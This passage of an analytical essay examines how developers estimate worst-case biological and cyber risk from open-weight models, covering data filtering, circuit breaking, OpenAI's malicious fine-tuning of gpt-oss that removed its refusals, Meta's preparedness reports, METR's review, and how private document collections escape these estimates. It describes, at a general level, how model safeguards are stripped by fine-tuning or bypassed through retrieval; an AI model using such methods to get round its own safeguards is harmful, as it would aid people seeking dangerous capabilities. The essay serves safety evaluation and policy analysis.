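O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on 24,453 scientific papers related to the test, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They report that all the models improved, but the filtered ones remained noticeably worse than the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps at most.

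The difference was even clearer after further training on Wikipedia text that contained nothing about biological threats. The filtered models' scores did not change, while models whose knowledge the researchers had only suppressed after the original training quickly regained it.

O'Brien and colleagues think good training data may be the main obstacle, and cite a figure of over $200,000 for creating the WMDP datasets and tests. They don't claim that 10,000 training steps is a lot, since anyone able to run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost.

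A private collection weakens the argument from scarce data, since its holder already has data that others would struggle to assemble. But the collection may still be too small to train on. The researchers trained their filtered models on more than 24,000 papers, and the models still didn't catch up. Retrieval only has to find the right page, so the argument is much stronger against fine-tuning than against retrieval.

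The resistance to fine-tuning may also be weaker than it looks. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, summarize an experiment in which Rathi and Radford filtered a medical subject from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning restored the unfiltered level with less than 0.2% as many tokens as pretraining had used, and larger models needed a smaller share. For a model trained on 550 billion tokens, 0.2% would be 1.1 billion, over three times what O'Brien and colleagues used for fine-tuning. The subjects and methods differ, but this rough comparison suggests that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models might have caught up with unfiltered ones if given a few times more data.

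Marosi and Antal found a similar pattern when they withheld particular skills from models of chess, chemical notation and ordinary text. In chess, they left out the training signal for how to respond when the king is in check. When they later restored it, well-trained models learned the skill with at most 0.10–0.78% of the data that a new model needed. The figure rises to 3.1–7.5% if it includes a short warm-up on other data. The same models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn an artificial rule of equal difficulty as to learn the check skill, so the saving came largely from what they already knew about chess.

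A model needs less data to fill a gap in its knowledge when it already knows more about related subjects. Marosi and Antal conclude that filtering delays a capability, and that better models need less data to regain it. If that also holds for hazardous science, a filter that withstood training on 300 million tokens in a mediocre 6.9-billion-parameter model could fail after far fewer in a good one.

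### The closed-book and open-book test

In a closed-book test, a model answers from its parameters alone. In an open-book test, it also gets a relevant passage. O'Brien and colleagues built one of each from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write a multiple-choice question about each abstract. The questions were meant to be ones an expert could answer without the abstract, and a nonexpert would find hard without it but trivial with it.

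Although the filtered models had resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, they came close to the unfiltered model's performance when given the abstracts. Without the abstracts, they scored near chance.

This makes sense because the filtered models were still trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of other text, from which they learned to understand a paragraph and pick out the sentence that answers a question. Filtering out virology leaves that reading comprehension intact, and a developer couldn't remove it without making the model useless.

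Even with the abstract, a small gap remained between the filtered and unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models may perform best when they combine knowledge in their parameters with information in the passage. If so, the gap could grow with harder documents, because an abstract written for a broad scientific audience explains more than an internal memo.

The result could also help developers of closed-weight models. O'Brien and colleagues propose that these developers filter their training data and then connect the model to a database of sensitive material only for users they trust. This depends on the developer controlling the database, and the developer of an open-weight model can't control what people connect it to.

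### Can a model be made to misread the passage?

If filtering can't stop a model from using a document, the developer could try to disrupt the model while it reads. Circuit breaking is a training method that does this for chosen harmful topics. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Let h(x) stand for the activations that a text x produces in the original model, and h′(x) for those it produces after circuit breaking. The training has two goals:

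- for harmless text, h′(x) ≈ h(x), so that the model works as before
- for text on the chosen topics, h′(x) · h(x) ≈ 0, so that the new activations are at right angles to the old ones and no longer carry the same information

O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to their filtered models and gave them the open-book test. These models did badly even though the test supplied the answer. The two defenses complemented each other, because filtering had removed the knowledge and circuit breaking interfered with reading about it.

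Circuit breaking isn't a lasting solution because it is one of the safeguards that fine-tuning removes easily. No defense in the study withstood fine-tuning and retrieval together. Passing separate tests against fine-tuning and retrieval therefore doesn't prove that a model resists both at once. Casper and colleagues list building a safeguard that resists both tampering and retrieval as an unsolved problem for open-weight models.

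O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology. They had Claude rewrite the biology papers with false information and mixed the results into the last stage of training. The false papers gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and training on them often increased the filtered models' scores on the threat-related questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology taught the models enough about the style of the subject to guess better. Models sometimes ignore retrieved text that contradicts what they learned, so firm false beliefs might still make a model distrust a true passage. The researchers judged these models by their knowledge and their resistance to fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether false beliefs have this effect.

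### What the open-book test leaves out

The test gives the model a perfect search result, so it sets r to 1 in the formula above and measures a for an easy passage. O'Brien and colleagues describe it as retrieval with "no noisy, misleading, or conflicting information". An actual archive probably has all three, so in this respect the test overstates what a filtered model could do with real documents.

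However, these results may understate what retrieval can do, because the models were small. They had 6.9 billion parameters, no training in following instructions, and weaker abilities than other open-weight models of the same size. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the WMDP-Bio questions. A current open-weight model is far better at understanding text and can run its own searches, so it might do well with documents that these models could not have used.

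The questions also covered only proxy knowledge about biology, and choosing the right option about an abstract is very different from carrying out a project. The study is good evidence that filtering leaves a model's ability to use a supplied passage mostly intact, but it is not evidence of how much a filtered model would help someone build anything, and O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that it is.

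### Does a model need to know a field to search it well?

The open-book test skips the step of deciding what to look for, where knowledge of the field probably matters most. Casper and colleagues ask how a model that is ignorant of a field would compare with a competent one on complex real-world tasks if both could search. They think the competent model may well be better at finding answers, because human experts are better than nonexperts at finding answers on the web to questions in their field. When they published their paper in March 2026, they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

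Some studies published since then bear on the question indirectly. Singh and colleagues measured how the benefit of retrieval changes with the amount of training a model has had. They fitted the reduction in loss from retrieval with the formula

gain = C · (N/10<sup>9</sup>)<sup>−δ</sup> · (D/(10N))<sup>−ζ</sup> · log(1 + ηR/10<sup>9</sup>)

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of pretraining tokens, R the number of tokens in the searchable collection, and the other letters are fitted constants. The loss here measures how little probability the model gives to the correct answer. On seven of nine benchmarks δ and ζ came out positive, meaning that retrieval helped small and lightly trained models more. This looks like good news for the ignorant searcher.

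But when Singh and colleagues counted correct choices on multiple-choice tests, the pattern mostly reversed, and the larger and better-trained models gained more. A retrieved passage can raise the probability that a weak model assigns to the right answer without raising it above the probabilities of the wrong ones. Accuracy, which favors the competent searcher, is the more relevant measure because a user needs the right answer, not just a higher probability for it.

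This still isn't the comparison that Casper and colleagues asked for, because a model with less pretraining is worse at everything, including reading, while a filtered model may be excellent at everything except one field. Singh and colleagues' largest model had three billion parameters, and their system searched once per question using the question itself as the query, so the models didn't have to write their own.

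The chess experiments by Marosi and Antal come closer to testing an otherwise competent model with a single gap. They trained some models only on games in which nobody gives check, then showed them positions with a king in check. These models ranked the player's move first among the legal replies in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models with normal training. Although they had never seen a check in training, their judgment about which legal reply was best was nearly normal.

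The models trained without checks were much worse than the normally trained models at telling which replies were legal. The researchers built pairs of positions using the same two moves, so that the legal move in one position was illegal in the other, and vice versa. Those models preferred the legal move in both positions of a pair 65–78% of the time, compared with 93–97% for the normally trained ones.

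By analogy, a strong model that has missed one scientific topic may keep most of the judgment it needs and lack mainly the specific rules, which a document can state. Its ignorance would then do little to stop it from using retrieved documents. The analogy is limited because these models play chess, and Marosi and Antal filled the gap by training rather than by supplying a document. Another of their results is less encouraging for a model with such a gap, because learning one part of the missing subject didn't teach it the rest. After they taught a model to answer checks by a knight, which a player can't block, it got no better at positions where blocking was the only legal reply.

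*Search From the Start* suggests that skill at searching is partly separate from knowledge of a field. Its search-trained models kept their advantage over conventionally trained models after both had gone through the same kind of fine-tuning. If searching is a general skill, a model could learn it on ordinary subjects and then apply it to a field it has never studied. It remains uncertain how well that would work in a field with its own vocabulary.

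On this evidence, a strong model that lacks knowledge of the field would probably do almost as well as one that has it when the documents are well organized and explain their terms. It would probably fall further behind when the documents require a lot of background or when the answer depends on noticing that something is missing. A weapons program's internal papers seem more likely to be of the second kind. These predictions about performance are based on small models and chess, so they warrant little confidence.

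For many releases, this question will matter less than it seems to, because someone with a private collection can choose an open-weight model whose developer didn't filter out the relevant science. That model's weights already contain the published parts of the field and lack only what is in the private documents. This is closer to the news test by Ovadia and colleagues, where retrieval did best. The models in that test had learned plenty about the United States but not what had happened there that autumn.

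## How do developers estimate the worst case for an open-weight model?

Gryphon Free Response, one of OpenAI's biology tests, requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version of gpt-oss scores about 0% because it always refuses. OpenAI trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, and that copy scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%. Anyone who downloads the model can try the same kind of training, so the 0% score is a poor estimate of what the model could do for them.

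In this experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained a copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible, an approach they call malicious fine-tuning (MFT). They point out that developers of other recent open-weight models had instead estimated possible harm by reporting how often their models refuse unsafe requests.

Let C(M, a) stand for how capable model M is when someone uses method a on it, where a method can be a prompt, a set of tools, a kind of training, or a combination of these. If A is the set of methods open to an adversary, and T is the part of that set that the developer tries, then

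max<sub>a∈T</sub> C(M, a) ≤ max<sub>a∈A</sub> C(M, a)

The left side is the developer's estimate and the right side is the true worst case. Apart from measurement noise, the estimate can therefore be too low but not too high. If a developer tests only the released version, T contains only one method.

### The adversary OpenAI assumed

Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary who understands machine learning, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect data on the harmful subject, and can spend seven figures in dollars on computing time. This adversary can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but can train it a good deal further. To simulate this adversary, the researchers used OpenAI's most effective training methods. Few outsiders could match those methods, so the estimate could be too high for a typical adversary, who couldn't do some of what OpenAI tried.

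This adversary is also far more skilled than the novices in OpenAI's definition of High. The researchers note that assembling some of the training data probably took more expertise than a novice has, and they think this helps them estimate the upper bound on uplift to novices. That seems reasonable, because an expert could do the training and then give the model to novices.

A large developer can match an adversary's skill and budget, but matching their data is harder. OpenAI assumed an adversary who "is able to collect in-domain data for harmful capabilities", but its experiment could use only the data that OpenAI itself could collect.

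OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability, and the study covers two of them, biology and cybersecurity. The researchers left out the third, AI self-improvement, because gpt-oss was not close to the High level in that category and they thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

### Training the model for biology

The researchers started from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. In one part of the training, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its performance on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

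To improve the model's performance in biology, the researchers trained it with reinforcement learning and let it browse the web while it worked on each question. This training could improve the model's search skills as well as its knowledge. OpenAI had reason to expect this to work, because browsing had substantially raised biology scores in its earlier studies.

Some of the training questions were public, including the biology part of GPQA and the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP. Others belonged to OpenAI, such as a set about tacit knowledge that it had created with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. In early experiments, gpt-oss had trailed experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. So the researchers had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to spot them. They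 also added browsing tasks that OpenAI had used to train Deep Research, its tool for long web searches.

### The tests and the baselines

OpenAI's main results come from four tests, which it compared with the performance of human experts.

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a published laboratory protocol and answer in a few words | 54% (80th-percentile expert) |
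| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% |
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about know-how that may require knowing people in the field | 80% (the experts' most common answers) |
| TroubleshootingBench | Work out what went wrong in an unpublished protocol | 80th percentile of 12 experts |

The baselines differ in difficulty. On the tacit knowledge test, a model has to match the experts' collective answer, which is harder than matching a typical expert. On Gryphon Free Response, a model can beat the experts' 20% and still answer poorly.

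The researchers also compared gpt-oss with o3 and three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They used a "helpful-only" version of o3, without the usual refusals, to represent what an adversary might get from a closed-weight model by evading its safeguards. They did not fine-tune those three open-weight models, but used prompts and repeated sampling to get around their refusals.

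#### TroubleshootingBench

A published protocol makes a weak test question if the model was trained on it or can look it up. OpenAI blocked some websites during ProtocolQA to prevent models from looking up the answers, but blocking doesn't help if the answers were in the training data. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI therefore asked biologists with PhDs to write out protocols that they had personally used in the laboratory and that weren't online. Any protocol that drew on a publication had to differ substantially from it in several steps.

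The experts wrote three questions about each protocol. For each question, they introduced a mistake into a step and described the experiment's outcome. They concentrated on hands-on steps, where success depends on tacit knowledge. They submitted more than 100 protocols, and quality checks reduced these to 52. Twelve independent experts then answered one question per protocol, and the models answered the same 52 questions. The test is small, so a score of 30% has a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points from the number of questions alone.

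Wallace and colleagues don't say whether the model receives the protocol with the question. It probably does, because a mistake in an unpublished procedure would be nearly impossible to find without the steps. If so, TroubleshootingBench is an open-book test with unpublished documents, though each document is short and the model doesn't have to search for it.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss fell short of the experts at troubleshooting protocols, even after extra training on that skill. If the protocols were in the prompt, having the right unpublished page wasn't enough to match the experts, as one would expect for questions about practical skill.

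### How dangerous was the fine-tuned model?

The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on the tacit knowledge test and lower on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so the argument for release runs roughly

C(gpt-oss, MFT) ≲ C(o3) < High

This depends on whether the tests track real danger and how far o3 was below the High threshold. The gap may have been small, since METR (2025) describes o3 as close to the threshold, so a modest underestimate of gpt-oss could matter. METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed the experiments, and 9 of its 17 recommendations were adopted. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, its Safety Advisory Group also reviewed the testing, and Wallace and colleagues report that their findings contributed to the decision to release.

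The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, but mostly by small margins. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 on ProtocolQA. On Gryphon Free Response, its differences from all three other models were within the noise. It had a statistically significant lead on TroubleshootingBench, but so did gpt-oss before fine-tuning.

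In the same notation, the capability that a release adds is

marginal capability = max<sub>a</sub> C(M<sub>new</sub>, a) − max<sub>M,a</sub> C(M, a)

where M in the last term ranges over existing open-weight models. OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not its competitors', so it probably underestimated the last term and overestimated the difference. The researchers acknowledge this, and for a release decision it errs on the cautious side.

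OpenAI made a partial exception for browsing. To estimate what an existing open-weight model could do with a browser, it tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek R1. It used this baseline in tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. The tests covered human pathogens, molecular biology, virology troubleshooting, and knowledge that only a few experts have. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and only about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for OpenAI to include.

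An older open-weight model with web search came within a few points of what OpenAI achieved with its best training methods. Perplexity may also have fine-tuned the model, so retrieval may not account for the whole result. But an adversary wouldn't have needed OpenAI's resources to get that close.

The researchers tried two other ways to find hidden capability. They had the model answer each question many times and took the most common answer, which didn't improve scores on the tacit knowledge or troubleshooting tests. They also checked whether gpt-oss was weaker in biology because OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in its pretraining by about half. gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that had the full data. This is consistent with the finding by O'Brien and colleagues that filtering works, because they removed nearly all the relevant text.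 A model that sees half of the documents on a subject can still learn most of what they have in common.

### Why browsing helped in biology but not in cybersecurity

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to anti-refusal training and the browsing tool, which implies that further training on biology itself contributed less. This fits the experiments on harmless subjects, in which retrieval usually worked better than fine-tuning for supplying facts.

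Their remark combines the effects of removing refusals and of browsing, but the tests help to separate them. The released model refused a substantial share of questions only on Gryphon Free Response, so removing refusals must explain much of the gain there. It refused few questions on the other three tests, so browsing probably explains more of any improvement on those.

If that is right, much of what OpenAI's experiment achieved doesn't require a seven-figure budget, because models without refusals are easy to download and gpt-oss could already browse when it was released. But an ordinary user couldn't easily replicate the extra training in browsing.

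In the cybersecurity half of the study, the researchers trained the model on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which players attack deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden string. The model had a command line with security tools and a browser that blocked pages containing the solutions. Training raised its score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error. On five harder exercises in simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints.

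Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time. Removing refusals made no difference either, because the original model never refused these tasks. Most failures happened because the model handled long tasks poorly. It wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools, ignored hints, or gave up on promising approaches too early. Neither training on successful examples nor choosing the best of several possible actions at each step raised scores by more than four percentage points.

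The contrast suggests that retrieval helps most when a model lacks a fact and much less when it can't carry out a long plan. The biology tests were mostly question-and-answer, so they were well suited to showing a benefit from browsing. A real biological project would also involve long plans, and the benefit there might be closer to what OpenAI found in cybersecurity. But gpt-oss is a 2025 model, and a newer one that manages its time and tools better could make more use of the documents it finds.

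### How Meta tested its open-weight models

Meta made a different assumption about the adversary when it assessed Code World Model, an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters. In its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta assumed that the malicious user is not an expert in developing language models, so it left out malicious fine-tuning. It plans to explore fine-tuning in later evaluations. Zhang warned about this kind of mismatch between developers.

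The assumption is a weak reason to ignore fine-tuned versions, because a user without such expertise can download one that somebody else has made. Leaving them out may not have mattered much for refusals, since Code World Model refused none of the questions in Meta's text-only biology and chemistry tests. But Meta didn't measure how much better the model would become with training in a dangerous subject.

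Instead, Meta tried six prompts on some tests and compared Code World Model with three existing open-weight models. Code World Model scored 78.1% on WMDP-Bio, while the others scored between 83.2% and 86.4%. On SecureBio's virology test it scored 23.8%, close to the expert baseline of 22% and far below the 40.7% that Meta measured for gpt-oss-120b. Meta concluded that releasing the model would add no frontier risk beyond what the existing models posed. The report is dated May 2026, but Meta consulted its web sources in September 2025, so it probably compared the model with those available then.

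One of Meta's tests did include retrieval. LitQA2 is a set of harmless biology questions that usually require a specific scientific paper. Meta ran it with and without a tool that searched a collection of papers. The model had to write its own queries and could call the tool up to five times. This is more realistic than the open-book test by O'Brien and colleagues, which gave the model the right abstract, but the collection was still ideal because it held every paper the questions needed.

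Meta writes that access to the papers "dramatically lifts performance". In LAB-Bench, a suite of biology research tests, LitQA2 was the only test on which any of the models reached the expert baseline. With the search tool, Code World Model did about as well as Qwen3-Coder, which has 15 times as many parameters. Meta cautions that high-quality tools may hide differences between models that would show up in other settings. If search lets a small model perform as well as a large one, tests without search may also be a poor guide to which release adds risk.

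#### Muse Glimmer

Meta's next open-weight assessment involved Muse Glimmer, a model much better suited to searching private files. It has 30 billion parameters and came out in August 2026. A compressed version runs offline on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists document analysis among the model's intended uses. Meta's model card, *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, gives it a score of 74.6 on DeepSearch QA, a benchmark of multi-step search, ahead of two other models of similar size.

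For chemical and biological risks, the card reports scores on six knowledge and troubleshooting benchmarks and a rating on a separate set of high-risk tasks. It reports no tests in these domains after malicious fine-tuning, with web search, or with a document collection. Meta measured how well the model searches and what it knows about dangerous subjects, but apparently did not test the two together. Meta rated the chemical and biological risk "moderate or lower", partly because the model performed like others of its size and worse than larger open-weight models.

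For its methods, Meta refers readers to its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers the closed-weight model from which it derived Muse Glimmer. The report excludes malicious fine-tuning because Meta assumes that users can't access the weights. That assumption is sensible for Muse Spark but doesn't apply to Muse Glimmer, whose weights anyone can download.

The Muse Spark report also describes 44 high-risk tasks that Meta wrote with outside specialists, covering obstacles that would otherwise stop a chemical or biological attack. Because the material was sensitive, Meta ran the tests on isolated computers and gave the models no tools. It regards the scores as lower bounds and expects that a system with document uploads or internet access would probably do significantly better. Meta didn't measure how much better, but its evaluators evidently don't think tests without retrieval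 capture the worst case.

The table shows what each developer reports for chemical and biological risks. It includes Muse Spark because Muse Glimmer's assessment was based on Muse Spark's methods.

| Model | Malicious fine-tuning | Web search | Supplied documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes, in training and testing | No searchable collection, but TroubleshootingBench probably supplies one unpublished protocol at a time |
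| Code World Model (Meta) | No | None reported | Yes, a searchable set of harmless published papers |
| Muse Spark (Meta, closed-weight) | No | None in the high-risk tasks | None in the high-risk tasks |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | None reported | None reported | None reported |

OpenAI did by far the most to find a worst case, but Meta's LitQA2 test comes closer to showing what a model can do when it has to search a fixed collection of documents. Neither company reports combining such a collection with malicious fine-tuning.

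### Comparing a release with models that already exist

Both companies rely partly on marginal risk, so their conclusions depend on which models people can already download. Meta's reports give several models' scores on SecureBio's tests. The figures below are percentages from tests without malicious fine-tuning.

| Model | Molecular biology | Human pathogens | Virology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code World Model | 32.7 | 31.2 | 23.8 |
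| gpt-oss-120b | 47.4 | 48.1 | 40.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 45.1 | 53.8 | 41.6 |
| Muse Glimmer | 41.5 | 52.3 | 37.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.9 | 59.6 | 48.0 |
| Muse Spark (closed-weight) | 54.4 | 55.7 | 49.7 |

These scores come from three documents, so small differences mean little. Meta tested an older model, Llama 4 Maverick, for two of the documents. Its scores differed between the two by about one point in molecular biology and virology, but by 5.5 points on human pathogens.

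Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did about as well on these tests as Muse Spark. Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" for chemical and biological threats before adding safeguards, and released it only with refusals and user monitoring, neither of which an open-weight release can guarantee.

Meta's results on its high-risk tasks are similar. The table shows the share of tasks on which a model's answers earned at least half of the available points, which Meta calls "possibly enabling" or better. Meta doesn't name the open-weight model, but describes it as close to the best available.

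| Tasks | Muse Spark | Leading open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats (15) | 67% | 53% |
| Biological threats (16) | 50% | 56% |
| Operational execution (13) | 92% | 92% |

The gap is one task for biological threats and two for chemical threats. Meta also used the same open-weight model to grade every answer, including the model's own, which could have biased the grades in its favor. Even so, these results don't show a large difference between a closed-weight model that Meta considered too risky to deploy without safeguards and one that people could already download.

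This supports Meta's claim that Muse Glimmer adds little, because someone who wants the most capable open-weight model would choose a different one. But Kimi K3 is now part of the baseline for later models, so total risk can build up as Bengio and colleagues warned.

The marginal argument is weaker for private documents because it assumes that an adversary will use the strongest model available. Someone who wants to keep stolen files off other people's servers may be limited to their own hardware, so the relevant baseline for them is the best model that fits on one graphics card, not Kimi K3. Muse Glimmer may add little by that standard too, since it scores below Gemma4-31B, a model of similar size, on four of the six benchmarks in its card. But it scores 74.6 on DeepSearch QA, compared with 61.7 for Gemma4-31B, and search skill may matter most to someone whose documents already contain the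 facts.

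## Do those estimates cover documents the developer does not have?

The estimates only partly cover documents the developer does not have. In OpenAI's gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues consider three things an adversary could do: remove the model's refusals, train it on biology data, and connect it to the public web. They report no test in which the model searched a private collection of hazardous documents.

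The result on refusals also applies well to someone who has such a collection, because OpenAI's training reduced refusals to nearly 0% and no other method could reduce them much further.

The result on training applies less well to documents the developer does not have. OpenAI had only the data it could collect or generate itself. Someone with a stolen archive could train on that too, and the study does not show how much this would add. Experiments on harmless subjects suggest that it would usually add less than searching the same documents.

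Web search covers public documents, but not all of them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that on two of the troubleshooting tests, OpenAI blocked websites and used a classifier to flag attempts where the model might have cheated, and staff reviewed every flagged attempt. These precautions make sense in a test of whether a model can work out what went wrong in an experiment. But someone with a private collection may have the page that contains the answer and would only need to look it up, a situation OpenAI deliberately excluded from its tests.

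OpenAI's tacit knowledge test comes closer to covering private documents, because a laboratory's internal files might well contain the kind of know-how it measures. But OpenAI's model answered the questions without such files, so its score doesn't show what difference they would have made.

This gap isn't unique to OpenAI. The model card says that testing an open-weight release should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". Searching documents doesn't modify the model, so it is easy to leave out. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) go further than most in describing the worst case in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, produced by Concordia AI and Z.AI. They list eight things an adversary could do to a released model, such as fine-tuning it, merging it with another model, or editing its weights. All eight change the model or its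 internal processing. Although they recognize that the best-resourced actors may have proprietary data, they tell developers to assess what such an actor could extract "through fine-tuning".

### Limits that OpenAI's researchers acknowledge

Wallace and colleagues say they might have underestimated what an adversary could achieve, partly because their training sets were fairly small and covered only some of the relevant skills. Their cybersecurity data, for example, included plenty of cryptography exercises but no real zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about.

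They also gave the model only a basic browser or a command line. They cite earlier work in which models did better with added software that helped them keep track of a task and hand parts of it to other models. Such software would probably help more with an archive than with a short biology question, because answering from an archive may take many searches whose results the model has to compare.

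The third reason is the most relevant to missing documents. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data, and the researchers write that further pretraining on that material might achieve more than their reinforcement learning did. They point out that many harmful capabilities come from combining knowledge about the world, not from reasoning. OpenAI presumably still had the filtered documents, so it could have run this test, unlike one with somebody else's archive.

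More biology pretraining might add little, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had more biology data in pretraining. The researchers take this as a hint that an adversary wouldn't get quick gains that way. However, OpenAI had only halved the datasets, so the comparison is weak evidence about documents that the filter removed altogether. Casper and colleagues note that filtering has worked in some studies and failed in others. They add that the results are hard to compare because model cards often omit how much data the developer removed.

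Pretraining a model on documents missing from its training data costs more than supplying them in the prompt. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models performed nearly as well as an unfiltered one when the researchers included the relevant abstract in the prompt.

### METR's review

METR made 17 recommendations about the study's methods and marked 6 as highly urgent. OpenAI adopted about half. METR puts the number at 9, citing OpenAI's model card, but the table in METR's review adds up to 8. The discrepancy may come from an urgent request for clear criteria for rating a model High, which METR counts as only partly addressed. It counts the other five urgent recommendations as implemented. The model card combines the figures for METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, who together made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had labeled urgent.

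The changes improved OpenAI's existing tests. METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. OpenAI corrected an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, added training data similar to the test, and reported how often the model refused before and after training. OpenAI also added TroubleshootingBench in response to reviewers. None of METR's six urgent recommendations involved a private document collection.

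METR had little room to propose a test with private documents. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a recommendation was in scope only if OpenAI could carry it out within 14 business days using obtainable data. A secret weapons archive isn't obtainable, and that is not long to assemble a realistic substitute. METR also didn't assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, it cut one reference to an earlier draft of the study, but it says its conclusions did not change.

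In a footnote, METR adds that OpenAI didn't ask it whether gpt-oss would pose risks if someone with more resources than the assumed adversary improved the model's dangerous capabilities. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights. It's unclear whether a private archive counts as a resource in this sense. If it does, the question METR reviewed doesn't cover the person holding it. Even if the question does cover that person, OpenAI's experiments don't measure what the archive would add.

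The gap is also harder to assess because OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High in advance but didn't share them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much private documents would have to raise a fine-tuned gpt-oss's scores before OpenAI would have rated it High.

### When is the estimate an upper bound?

Let S(f, d) be the score of version f of a model when it can search the documents d. Suppose the developer tries a set of versions F and a set of document collections K, while an actor could use the versions F′ and the collections K′. Then

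estimate = max<sub>f∈F, d∈K</sub> S(f, d)

worst case = max<sub>f∈F′, d∈K′</sub> S(f, d)

For gpt-oss, F contains the released model and OpenAI's fine-tuned versions, and K contains two entries, no documents and the public web (w). For an actor with a private collection p, K′ also contains w + p.

The developer wants to know that the worst case is no higher than the estimate. Assume, generously, that the developer is at least as good at training as the actor, so that for any given documents, its best version scores at least as high as the actor's best version. Then

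worst case ≤ max<sub>f∈F, d∈K′</sub> S(f, d)

The right side combines the developer's training with the actor's documents. It is certain to be no higher than the estimate in two cases. In the first, the developer has tested the private documents too, so K includes everything in K′. In the second, the private documents add nothing, so S(f, w + p) ≤ S(f, w) for every version f in F.

If neither condition holds, at least one version scores higher with the private documents than without them, and the experiment doesn't limit how much higher. More training won't fix this, because it adds entries to F but doesn't change K. The estimate might still exceed the worst case if the developer's advantage in training raised scores more than the documents would. But the developer would have to know the size of both effects to tell, and it has measured only what its own training achieved.

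It would also be risky to measure the benefit of documents on one version of the model and add it to another version's score. Ovadia and colleagues found that fine-tuning could make a model much worse at using retrieved passages, so the version that scores highest with web search alone may not be the best one for someone with an archive.

A high score on a test proves that at least one method works, but a low score doesn't rule out methods nobody tried. Simulated tampering therefore gives a higher lower bound on worst-case behavior than ordinary tests do, and it gives an upper bound only under assumptions like the ones above. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary tests give only a lower bound, but they are too optimistic in writing that simulated tampering provides "tighter upper bounds". Zhang quotes a more careful statement by David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the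 Canadian institute Mila, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

### An invented example

Some made-up numbers show how large the difference could be. Suppose a test has 100 questions. Public sources contain the answers to 60 of them, only a private collection contains the answers to another 25, and the last 15 require hands-on experience that nobody has written down. The questions aren't multiple-choice, so guessing earns no points.

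The developer fine-tunes its model, gives it web search, and finds that it answers 80% of the 60 public questions, or 48. An actor uses the same model without fine-tuning, and it answers 70%, or 42. But the actor's model can also search the private collection. It finds the right passage 80% of the time and reads it correctly 90% of the time, which gives 25 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 18 more correct answers.

| Questions | Number | Fine-tuned, web search | Not fine-tuned, with private documents |
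|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable from public sources | 60 | 48 | 42 |
| Answerable only from private documents | 25 | 0 | 18 |
| Answerable only from hands-on experience | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 48 | 60 |

The developer's estimate is 48, but the actor reaches 60 without any training. Even perfect fine-tuning would only have brought the developer's model to 60, because the public sources don't cover more than that. The true worst case is higher still, because an actor with both the developer's fine-tuned model and the private documents would get 48 + 18 = 66, provided the fine-tuning didn't make the model worse at reading passages.

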